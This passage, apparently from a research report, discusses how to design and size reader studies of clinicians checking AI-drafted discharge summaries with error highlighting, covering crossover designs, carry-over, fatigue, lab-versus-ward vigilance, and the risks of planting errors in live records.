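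One reader's results on different errors aren't independent, because careful readers tend to catch more errors than hurried ones. The usual correction multiplies the required number of exposures by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors per reader and ρ is the within-reader correlation. With ten errors per reader and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the study needs about 185 exposures per condition instead of 97.

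The table uses the same correlation and 11.4 minutes per review.

| Errors per reader | Readers per condition | Hours per reader, one error per summary | Hours per reader, one error per ten summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 | 1 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 19 | 1.9 | 19 |
| 20 | 15 | 3.8 | 38 |
| 40 | 12 | 7.6 | 76 |

Going from 10 to 40 errors quadruples each reader's work but reduces the number of readers needed per condition by only seven. Each condition still needs at least ten readers, however many errors each one reads, because 97 × 0.1 is 9.7.

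A correlation of 0.1 may be too low. If readers detect 50 percent of errors on average, it means their true detection rates have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Among the three clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues, the standard deviation without highlights was 27 points, though some of that spread is due to chance. If the correlation is 0.3, a study with ten errors per reader needs 36 readers per condition, compared with 19 at a correlation of 0.1.

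Ignoring the correlation between results from the same participant can make an inconclusive result look statistically significant. Takayama and colleagues estimated that AI drafts saved 59 seconds per discharge summary. Their main analysis, which accounted for each doctor having written several summaries, gave a p-value of 0.18. When they treated every summary as independent, the estimate stayed at 59 seconds but the p-value fell to 0.047.

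### Readers and errors are both samples

A hospital wants to know how highlighting will work for its own clinicians and for errors that nobody planted. The study's readers and errors are samples from those larger groups, and having many readers can't make up for having very few errors, or the reverse.

In *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, Hillis and Schartz (2018) show that a study with fewer readers needs more patients. They use data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI display. To detect a difference of 0.05 in the area under the ROC curve, a similar study would need 170 patients with six readers, or 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, preferably more, for any claim about readers in general. They advise researchers who have fewer to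 limit their conclusions to the readers who took part. Small panels are common in radiology. Of the 51 studies in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, 69 percent had fewer than ten readers, and the median was six.

The same limit applies to errors. If the benefit of a flag varies across errors with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average benefit in a study with five errors could easily be 18 points too high or too low, however many clinicians take part. With 20 errors, that margin shrinks to 9 points. We can learn a great deal about one wrong apixaban dose by having two hundred readers check it, but very little about outdated medications or missing allergies. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* therefore argues that anyone repeating an experiment should draw new test items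 as well as new participants, and will often need more items than the original had.

Researchers can add variety without adding to anyone's workload by giving readers different cases. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, 16 readers covered 480 prostate scans by reading 30 each. But if only one reader sees each planted error, researchers can't tell whether a missed error was hard to spot or the reader was weak. A good compromise is to give each error to several readers, but not necessarily all of them.

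### Separate groups or every condition for every reader

With separate groups, each clinician reads either with highlights or without. In a crossover design, each clinician does both, so differences in general ability largely cancel out. With ten errors per reader in each condition and a correlation of 0.1, distinguishing detection rates of 60 and 40 percent takes about nine readers in a crossover and 38 in separate groups. Each crossover reader does twice the work, but the total workload is less than half that of separate groups. This advantage shrinks if highlighting helps some readers more than others. For example, if the benefit varies between readers with a standard deviation of 15 points, the crossover needs about 14 readers.

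Crossover studies have to balance the order of conditions, and a Latin square does this by putting every condition in every position equally often. Kamei and colleagues used a Latin square with four orders and assigned three of their 12 readers to each.

| | First set of texts | Second set | Third set | Fourth set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | No highlights | One colour | Two colours and explanations | Two colours |
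| Order 2 | One colour | Two colours | No highlights | Two colours and explanations |
| Order 3 | Two colours | Two colours and explanations | One colour | No highlights |
| Order 4 | Two colours and explanations | No highlights | Two colours | One colour |

Each display also immediately follows each of the others exactly once. But everyone read the four sets of texts in the same order, so if accuracy had dropped on the last set, Kamei and colleagues could not have told whether the readers were tired or the texts were hard.

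Rotation doesn't remove carry-over, the effect of one condition on behaviour in the next. A reader who finds one unflagged error has learned that the highlighting misses things, and may start checking everything. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports a large effect of this kind among 23 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke. All the students knew that it could fail, but only about half had experienced faults without an alarm during training. When the alarm first failed in the test, 80 percent of the students without that experience missed the fault, compared with 18 percent of the others. At the next fault without an alarm, 22 percent of the first group and 18 percent of the second missed it.

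One early error by an aid can affect how carefully participants check it for the rest of a session. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, ran a similar simulation with 88 students, some of whom received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start. At the end of the session, 4.5 percent of these students accepted another wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4 percent of those who had seen only correct ones. Among the students who worked for two hours, those who had seen the early error checked more of the relevant readings (97 versus 92 percent), and the gap didn't clearly narrow during the session.

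Carry-over would distort a highlighting study in two ways. Within the highlighted summaries, readers would catch more unflagged errors after finding the first one, which would hide some of the harm from trusting unmarked text. Readers who then moved to summaries without highlights might stay suspicious and catch more errors there too, making the flags look less useful by comparison. Randomising the order wouldn't cancel this out, because readers who started without highlights wouldn't bring the same suspicion to the highlighted summaries.

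The usual remedy for carry-over is a washout period, or gap between sessions. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* reports that radiologists often wait at least a month before they interpret the same case again. That helps them forget the case, but a clinician may well remember that the tool missed a penicillin allergy for longer than a month. Researchers should therefore use different summaries in each session and plan a separate analysis of the first session, before anyone has used the other condition. That analysis compares separate groups and has less power, but if its result differs sharply from the full result, carry-over is a likely reason.

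A mixed model can handle the remaining structure. It predicts the log-odds of catching an error, ln[P / (1 − P)], as

a + b·(highlighting) + c·(session) + u(reader) + v(summary)

Here b is the effect of highlighting and c is the effect of being in the second session. The random effects u and v account for differences in reader skill and summary difficulty. To separate flagged from unflagged errors, the researchers replace b with one effect for each. They should also let these effects vary between readers and between summaries. Otherwise, the model treats flags as equally helpful to everyone and may give too narrow a margin of error. Kamei and colleagues included random effects for readers and texts, but kept the effect of each display the same for every reader.

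### Fatigue, breaks and interruptions

The decline in detection over long sessions, called the vigilance decrement, varies a lot between studies. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* analysed six radiology experiments and found that, in those with timing data, readers sped up by 9 to 23 percent during a session. The share of abnormal cases they caught fell by 8 percentage points over 100 chest X-rays and by 41 points over 100 CT scans shown at a fixed speed. It did not clearly fall in sessions of 27 or 50 mammograms, and it rose by 15 points in the 27-case sessions.

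Evidence from real screening is more reassuring. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the mammograms of more than a million women in England, read by 360 experts. Cancer detection did not fall as experts read up to 200 mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. The experts also recalled fewer women for further tests as they went on, from 4.7 percent at the start to 3.2 percent at the 200th mammogram, mostly by avoiding false alarms. However, a Norwegian study found a small drop in cancers detected. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts in England did well partly because they set their own pace and chose when to take breaks.

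Checking a summary is self-paced, like reading a mammogram, so a session of about two hours is probably safe, although each case involves much more reading. Each reader should see the summaries in a different order, so that fatigue doesn't always affect detection of the same errors. Readers should be free to take breaks between summaries, and the software should log those breaks.

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* notes that clinicians reviewing charts at work are often interrupted and switch between tasks. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both experts and beginners monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. A study in a quiet room may therefore overestimate how vigilant clinicians are at work. Researchers could add one scripted phone call to each session, at the same point in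 both conditions, rather than random interruptions, which would mostly add noise to the review times.

### Should researchers impose time pressure?

Highlighting is meant for clinicians who can't check everything. With unlimited time, a conscientious reader can compare every sentence with the record, and the flags will seem to make little difference. Time pressure makes readers choose what to check, so it may reveal both the benefit of flags and the danger that readers will miss errors in unmarked text.

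But a time limit can also create the result. If the limit is so short that nobody can finish without flags, highlighting will almost certainly look helpful, and a slightly longer limit might erase the benefit. A limit on each summary is particularly artificial, because clinicians can spend longer on a difficult patient and save time on an easy one. The fixed limit in the study by Kamei and colleagues didn't allow this.

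A time limit for the whole session is better than one for each summary. Readers still have to hurry, but they decide how to divide their time, and researchers can see whether highlighting changes that decision. Researchers should base the limit on timings from the ward or a pilot, and keep it the same with and without highlights.

### A workable study plan

The following plan uses 40 clinicians and 24 summaries of about 30 sentences each, in two sets of 12. Each set has ten planted errors, all of them wrong statements that could harm a patient. Four summaries in each set have no planted error, six have one and two have two, so readers can't stop looking once they have found one. (Omissions would need marks on the source record, and are better left to a separate study.)

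Each clinician reads one set with highlights and the other without, in two sessions four weeks apart. Half start with highlights, and each set appears equally often in each condition and session. Each of the ten rotating versions described earlier flags seven of the ten errors. Every error is therefore read by 40 clinicians, 20 without highlights and 20 with them. Of the 20 with highlights, 14 see the error flagged and 6 see it unflagged.

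The false flags come from running the real detector on the corrected summaries. At the false-flag rate calculated earlier from Bedi and colleagues' figures, a highlighted session has about 36 false flags, or three per summary. Only 16 percent of all flags in the session are correct, which is close to what a clinician might see at work.

Readers edit each summary until they are ready to sign it. They have two hours per session, an average of ten minutes per summary. No single summary has a time limit, and the clock stops for breaks. Errors in summaries that readers never reach count as missed, and a second analysis leaves those summaries out. The software logs visits to the record, and readers complete the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after each session.

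| | Hours |
|---|---|
| 40 clinicians, two sessions of two hours | 160 |
| Two clinicians checking all 24 summaries beforehand | 74 |
| Ten more clinicians reading at a realistic error rate | 40 |
| Total | 274 |

The checking time is based on a study reported by Clinical Trials Arena, in which a trained clinician took an average of 92 minutes to label the hallucinations in one AI summary. The ten additional clinicians are the extra group suggested earlier. They read the same 24 summaries, but with only two errors left in and with the detector's own flags. If the main group's summaries contained one error per ten summaries and each reader still had to encounter 20 errors, the group's reading time alone would rise from 160 to about 1,330 hours.

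The researchers should recruit 50 clinicians for the main group, since about a fifth of the participants dropped out of the trial by Takayama and colleagues, and replace anyone who leaves with a reserve. They should also run a small pilot with other clinicians to check the reading time, baseline detection rate and time budget.

The study would have 80 percent power to detect a gain of about 15 points on flagged errors or a loss of about 18 points on unflagged ones. The first session alone could reliably detect only a loss of about 27 points or more on unflagged errors, so it would reveal severe carry-over but not mild carry-over. These figures assume that readers catch about half of the errors without highlights, that the within-reader correlation is 0.1, and that the effect of highlighting varies with a standard deviation of 15 points both between readers and between errors. A hospital that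 considers a 10-point loss unacceptable would need a larger study, with more errors and more readers.

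## Whether vigilance in a study carries over to practice

If clinicians check summaries more carefully in a study than on the ward, the study's detection rates will be higher than those in practice, and its conclusion about whether highlighting helps could be wrong in either direction. Suppose readers in a study catch 80 percent of flagged errors, 40 percent of unflagged errors and 50 percent of errors in summaries without highlights. If the tool flags 70 percent of errors, highlighting raises the overall detection rate from 50 to 68 percent.

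On the ward, clinicians might check unmarked text half as often as in the study but still look up every flag. They would then catch 62 percent of errors with highlighting and 25 percent without it, so the study would have understated the benefit. If they also ignored most flags, and caught only 30 percent of flagged errors and 10 percent of unflagged ones, the benefit would disappear, because they would catch 24 percent of errors with highlighting and 25 percent without it.

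### How a study differs from a shift

Vigilance in a study may not carry over to practice. Study readers know they will be scored, expect errors and have time set aside. They also meet errors often and finish before careful checking can give way to habit. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, raise some of the same concerns about test readings of mammograms, which involve close scrutiny, an artificial setting and more abnormal images than usual.

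Soh and colleagues compared the performance of ten expert readers from an Australian screening programme in announced tests and in ordinary work. In the tests, each reader reinterpreted 200 mammograms that they had reported at work in the previous five years. Scores tended to be higher in the tests than at work, but the rise was statistically significant in only 4 of 15 comparisons.

The choice of images could explain that rise without any change in vigilance. A full set had ten cancers that the reader had caught at work and ten that the reader had missed, which fixed the score for ordinary work at 50 percent. For five of the ten readers, the researchers couldn't find ten missed cancers in almost five years of reports, so these readers' usual detection rate was probably well above 50 percent. They would probably do better on a second attempt in any setting.

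The same study provides better evidence about the effect of location. Five readers took the test both in their own clinic and in a laboratory. Both sets of results agreed about equally well with the original reports (0.72 and 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement), and nearly as well as two readings under identical conditions agreed with each other (0.77). Moving a reader study onto the ward may therefore make little difference if everyone still knows it is a test.

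Expecting errors probably makes readers look longer. In the chest X-ray experiments described earlier, radiologists who expected many abnormal images spent about twice as long on normal ones as those who expected few, with no clear change in skill. Extra time could matter more for summaries, because a reader who expects an error has a reason to open the record.

The evidence on protected time is mixed. *Radiologist Self-training* compares 325 readings of mammogram test sets at workshops with 237 at radiologists' workplaces and finds no significant difference in performance. But the two settings had different radiologists, and those at their workplaces may have waited for a quiet hour. Competing tasks probably matter more than location. William Small, who led the NYU Langone pilot of AI summaries, told Becker's Hospital Review that people doing many things at once are especially prone to automation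 bias.

There is much less evidence about habit. The 11 physicians in the Stanford University pilot discharged 384 patients in ten weeks, or about 35 each. At that rate, a reader study with 24 summaries covers about seven weeks of discharges in a few hours. If clinicians take six months to develop a habit of signing drafts they have barely read, a study that short won't detect it. Experiments on long sessions measure tiredness over hours rather than habits that form over months.

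### Why clinicians might do better at work

Clinicians on the ward have some advantages over study readers. They know the patient, they are responsible for what happens next, and their colleagues may catch what they miss.

Knowing the patient should help most with omissions. According to epocrates, many of the missing items in the Stanford summaries were events after the tool wrote its overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the clinical notes. A physician who had seen the patient that morning could notice such a gap, but a study reader who had only the notes the tool used could not.

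Whether colleagues catch what one reader misses depends on how the work is organised. In the screening programme that Soh and colleagues studied, two people read every mammogram independently. The researchers defined the missed cancers in the test sets as those that the first reader overlooked and later readers caught. A discharge summary often has only one reviewer before it leaves the hospital. A pharmacist with a separate medication list might still question the apixaban dose in the invented example, but a family doctor who reads "No known drug allergies" may have no reason to doubt it.

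The main evidence that clinicians do better at work than in studies comes from *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur and colleagues, 2008). Nine experienced radiologists rated mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. They had performed significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035), and their results there had also varied less from person to person.

Radiologists may have done better in the clinic because they were responsible for real patients, but Soh and colleagues suggest a simpler reason. The radiologists had computer-aided detection in the clinic and not in the laboratory. In an older study that also favoured the clinic, radiologists could use ultrasound and magnified images only there. If this explanation is right, they did better because they had more information, not because they were more careful. Researchers who test summaries should therefore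 give readers everything they would normally use, including laboratory results and medication lists, or the study may underestimate how many errors clinicians catch.

### Known cancers hidden in routine work

Researchers can measure vigilance directly by adding known cases to people's ordinary work without telling them which ones they are. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe did this with mammograms in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 cases with cancer and 50 normal cases to the routine screening work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. Each case had a fictitious name and went to one radiologist. None of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case.

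The additions raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 percent to 1 percent, which was still low enough to feel normal. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

| | Cancers missed | Normal cases reported as abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

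The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in routine work. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 19 to 44 percent, but even 19 percent is above the 12 percent missed in the laboratory. The 15 missed cancers were visible, since each was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers and seven were found by all six.

The difference can't be attributed to rarity alone, because the setting also changed. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that their decisions would not affect patients. Evans and colleagues say they couldn't separate the two effects because radiologists would have noticed at once if cancers had suddenly become common in routine work, and making cancers rare in the laboratory would have required thousands of normal cases. They think rarity is the better explanation, since people should be more motivated with real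 patients. They also point out that radiologists tended to raise fewer false alarms in routine work, as people usually do when targets are rare, though that difference could be due to chance.

Rarity may be only part of the explanation. By the signal detection formulas given earlier, the response criterion c rose from about −0.3 in the laboratory to 0.2 in routine work, so the radiologists became more reluctant to report a cancer. But d′, the measure of how well they could tell cancers from normal cases, also fell, from about 1.8 to 1.4. If they had only become more reluctant, a miss rate of 30 percent should have come with false alarms on about 10 percent of normal cases, but the actual figure was 20 percent. Interruptions or haste might account for the rest, although 50 normal cases are too few to be sure.

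This result is in the opposite direction from what Gur and colleagues found. In both comparisons, cancers were rarer in the clinic than in the laboratory, so rarity alone can't explain the disagreement. The experiment with inserted cases is more relevant to vigilance because the radiologists saw the same images in both settings and didn't know which cases were tests. If the detection rate of clinicians checking summaries fell by the same proportion, a rate of 50 percent in a study would become 40 percent on the ward. This is only an illustration, because nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment with text.

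### Permanent tests at airports

Airports run a similar test continuously. Software called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener checking the bag responds as usual and then learns that the threat was a test. Many countries require the system, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few of the test images must retrain and pass an exam before returning to work.

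Screeners usually catch 80 to 90 percent of these images. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, the figure was 88 percent. But some of the images are easy to recognise as tests. Fifty-one screeners rated a sample of 600 and judged that 34 percent had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object. Screeners also described guns lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide one. The share judged flawed or unrealistic was 65 percent for loose items in trays and 8 percent for bags. A screener who notices that an image is fake gets credit for a detection without having shown any skill at finding weapons. Similarly, a clinician might catch a planted error only because the altered sentence doesn't sound like the rest of the summary.

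High scores on test images also don't show that the whole checkpoint works. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) distinguishes projected images from covert tests, in which role players try to carry prohibited items through security. International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* reports a failure rate of about 80 percent in one round of US covert tests. The results are classified, so the figure comes from an unnamed source quoted by ABC News. The failures involved equipment and procedures as well as screeners. GAO's *Aviation Security* notes that in 2015 the US screening agency found deficiencies in its covert testing process.

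Frequent tests may also raise the vigilance they are supposed to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which had a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 test displays, each with a T and followed by feedback, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Adding the test displays raised the share of displays with a T from 10 to 25 percent. Later experiments suggested that the students did better because Ts seemed more common, and that feedback alone could not explain the improvement.

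The benefit in those experiments was mostly limited to targets that resembled the test items. A hospital that regularly planted wrong doses might train its clinicians to catch wrong doses but not false allergy statements. Its test scores would then be a poor guide to general vigilance. Evans and colleagues largely avoided this problem because each radiologist saw only about eight inserted cases in nine months and learned that a case was a test only after trying to file an abnormal report.

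### Which errors get past clinicians in real use

Some evidence comes from clinicians who reviewed AI drafts about their own patients. The most detailed is from the children's emergency department trial that Yesil describes, which its researchers posted on the preprint server medRxiv in October 2026. They randomly assigned 153 children to discharge documents that staff assembled from standard templates or to ones that an AI model drafted and clinicians reviewed. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts. The main outcome was how well families understood the documents, which was no better with the AI drafts.

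The clinicians removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements that the model had added (82 percent, with a plausible range of roughly 61 to 93 percent), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly (27 percent, with a range of roughly 13 to 48 percent). The ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even with such small numbers.

A clinician who has just examined a child will probably recognise an invented symptom, but may miss a wrongly expanded abbreviation because it can look like ordinary medical language. If "MS" is expanded to "multiple sclerosis" instead of "mitral stenosis", the result is still a real diagnosis, correctly spelled. Clinicians may also have noticed some wrong expansions and left them because they seemed harmless. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

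In all, the clinicians dealt with 24 of these 44 errors, or 55 percent. That is within the range of rates in published studies and slightly above the earlier first guess of a third to a half for clinicians who edit a summary with the record open. The trial therefore gives no sign that vigilance collapses in real care, although it took place at a single hospital and the mix of errors may differ elsewhere. No discrepancy in the 117 final documents was rated serious. But with only 58 AI-assisted documents, finding none is still compatible with serious errors in up to about 5 percent of such documents.

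In the NYU Langone pilot of 100 general medicine admissions, residents edited less of the AI summaries, and senior doctors then found more errors in them. Small attributes this to automation bias, because fluent text can convince clinicians that it is correct. That is plausible, but the AI drafts might also have started with more errors, so equally careful residents would have left more behind. The residents may have made fewer edits partly because the AI drafts needed less work in other ways, since the senior doctors rated them more complete and about as concise and coherent.

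After the pilot, NYU Langone linked every fact in a summary to the original note. It also planned a randomised trial to compare note quality and time spent between clinicians with and without the tool. To test Small's explanation, the researchers would also have to compare errors in the drafts with those in the signed summaries.

The Stanford pilot of a tool called MedAgentBrief collected physicians' own reports of errors. In detailed feedback on 100 summaries, they reported omissions in 25 percent, inaccuracies in 20 percent and made-up content in 2 percent, and considered 88 percent to have no potential for harm. These figures are useful for improving the tool, but they leave out any error that a physician didn't notice. Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries* reports that physicians thought the tool saved them more than 10 minutes per summary,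 while the computer logs suggested about three at best. Their sense of having checked a draft carefully may be no more reliable than their estimates of time saved.

### Why edit counts can't reveal missed errors

Clinicians in the children's trial edited most of the drafts but still missed most of the wrong expansions, so a high number of edits doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians are catching errors. Many edits have nothing to do with errors. The clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* said they shortened drafts, removed repetition and replaced casual wording so that a note wouldn't "read like a transcript". Guo and colleagues give examples of real edits, such as changing "pain" to "myalgia" or "cramping" to "cramping at night". They included only notes that clinicians had edited, so their sample can't show how often clinicians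 sign a draft unchanged.

To find the missed errors, reviewers have to compare the draft and the signed note with the source record.

| Draft | Signed note | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | The clinician corrected the error |
| Wrong | Wrong | The error survived review |
| Correct | Wrong | The clinician introduced an error |
| Correct | Correct | Any edit was a matter of style or detail |

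If the draft and the signed note both give apixaban 2.5 mg but the record gives 5 mg, the error survived. The detection rate for natural errors is the number corrected divided by the sum of those corrected and those that survived.

This comparison can be no more accurate than the search for errors. Fox and colleagues' reviewers found errors in 28 or 97 percent of the same notes, depending on how strict they were, and strictness could change the detection rate too. It would help if reviewers judged the drafts and signed notes in random order, without knowing which is which, so that they don't look harder for errors in AI text.

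The record isn't always right. If a clinician adds something the patient said at the bedside that nobody had written down, a comparison with the record would count that correct addition as an error. Reviewers should be able to mark such cases as uncertain or ask the clinician. Hospitals also have to keep the original draft and the source, which for AI scribes may mean keeping some recordings that NHS England would otherwise allow them to delete.

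### Planting errors in live records

A hospital could test clinicians under real working conditions, and still know where the errors are, by planting them in the drafts that clinicians review every day. This would be much more dangerous than the mammography experiment. The inserted mammograms belonged to invented patients, and the researchers blocked them from official interpretation, so a missed cancer could not lead to anyone getting the wrong treatment.

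That protection is hard to copy for discharge summaries, because doctors know who is on their ward and would soon notice a patient who doesn't exist. Researchers would have to put the error in a real patient's draft. If they changed a woman's penicillin allergy to "No known drug allergies" and the doctor missed it, the false statement could reach her family doctor.

As a safeguard, software could reveal the planted error and restore the original text when the clinician tries to sign the draft. But by then the clinician may already have acted on the draft, copied a sentence into another note or read the medication list to a pharmacist over the phone. If the clinician has combined the altered sentence with others, the software may also be unable to restore the original cleanly. A person would then have to check the summary before release, which would delay the patient's discharge.

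Researchers could reduce the danger by planting only harmless errors, such as a wrong occupation. But clinicians may reasonably ignore those, so researchers would learn little about whether they catch errors in doses and allergies. Researchers could plant serious errors more safely where the reviewer has never met the patient and no treatment depends on the summary. For example, they could give staff who check the quality of old summaries some about invented patients. Those staff would still not expect the errors, but they lack the advantages and distractions of a doctor on the ward.

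The 14 radiologists consented in advance, and an ethics board approved the study. Clinicians could likewise consent to receiving test errors at unknown times over the next year, and inserting them rarely would limit the effect on their behaviour. But a clinician can't accept a risk on a patient's behalf. Researchers would need either the patient's consent or a very strong case that the errors would always be intercepted, and that case seems hard to make for a wrong dose.

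Trust could suffer even if no patient came to harm. Clinicians who know that the hospital sometimes inserts false statements may stop relying on accurate drafts, or resent being tested while caring for patients. They might also mistake a strange natural error for a test and not report it. If managers disciplined clinicians based on the results, much as airports send screeners for retraining based on theirs, clinicians would have a reason to hunt for planted errors instead of reading the summary for the patient's sake.

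### Safer ways to measure vigilance at work

Simulation inside the hospital's record system avoids the risk to patients. Clinicians review summaries of invented patients in a training copy of the software they use every day, with the usual layout, links and alerts. Takayama and colleagues used six simulated patients to test how doctors edit AI drafts, and the same approach would work with planted errors. Researchers could schedule the session in the middle of a normal shift, so that readers are as busy and tired as usual. But the readers would still know it was a test, and they would have no memory of the patients from the morning round.

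Unlike a seeded-error study, an audit of ordinary work needs no planted errors and can continue for years. It can also cover far more readings than any reader study could. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2,937,312 mammogram readings from routine screening in Norway between 2012 and 2018. They examined how performance changed with an image's position in a batch, allowing for the time of day, the weekday and differences between radiologists.

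| | Planted errors in live records | Simulation in the record system | Audit of ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added risk to patients | Serious if interception fails | None | None |
| Clinicians know which cases are tests | No | Yes | There are no test cases |
| Answer key | Known in advance | Known in advance | Reviewers have to find the errors |
| Can show habits forming over months | Yes, if errors are rare | Only with repeated sessions | Yes |

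Identifying the errors is the laborious part of an audit. In breast screening, later tests and screening rounds reveal many of the cancers that a radiologist missed. Discharge summaries have no such follow-up, so reviewers have to look for the errors themselves. At the 92 minutes per summary mentioned earlier, checking 1,000 summaries for hallucinations would take more than 1,500 hours. If one summary in 20 had a serious error, reviewers would find about 50 such summaries. Software could select suspicious passages first, but reviewers would also need to check a random sample of the rest, or the audit would miss the same errors as the software.

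A cheaper way to test the argument about habit is to use computer logs. A hospital could record how often clinicians open the source for flagged and unmarked sentences in their first week with the tool, and again after three, six and twelve months. If they opened the source for 30 percent of unmarked sentences at the start and 5 percent a year later, a study of new users would be a poor guide to long-term vigilance. The drop might be harmless if clinicians had learned which sentences were safe to skip, so the hospital would also have to check whether more errors remained in the signed summaries.

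Hospitals can also randomise the highlighting instead of the errors. Half the clinicians would see flags and the other half would use the same tool without them, much as NYU Langone planned to do with its summaries. Reviewers would then count the natural errors each group left uncorrected. They could run the detector on both groups' drafts to compare the groups separately on errors it flags and errors it misses. Clinicians would know the hospital was studying the tool, but they would probably pay little attention to that after a few months of ordinary work.
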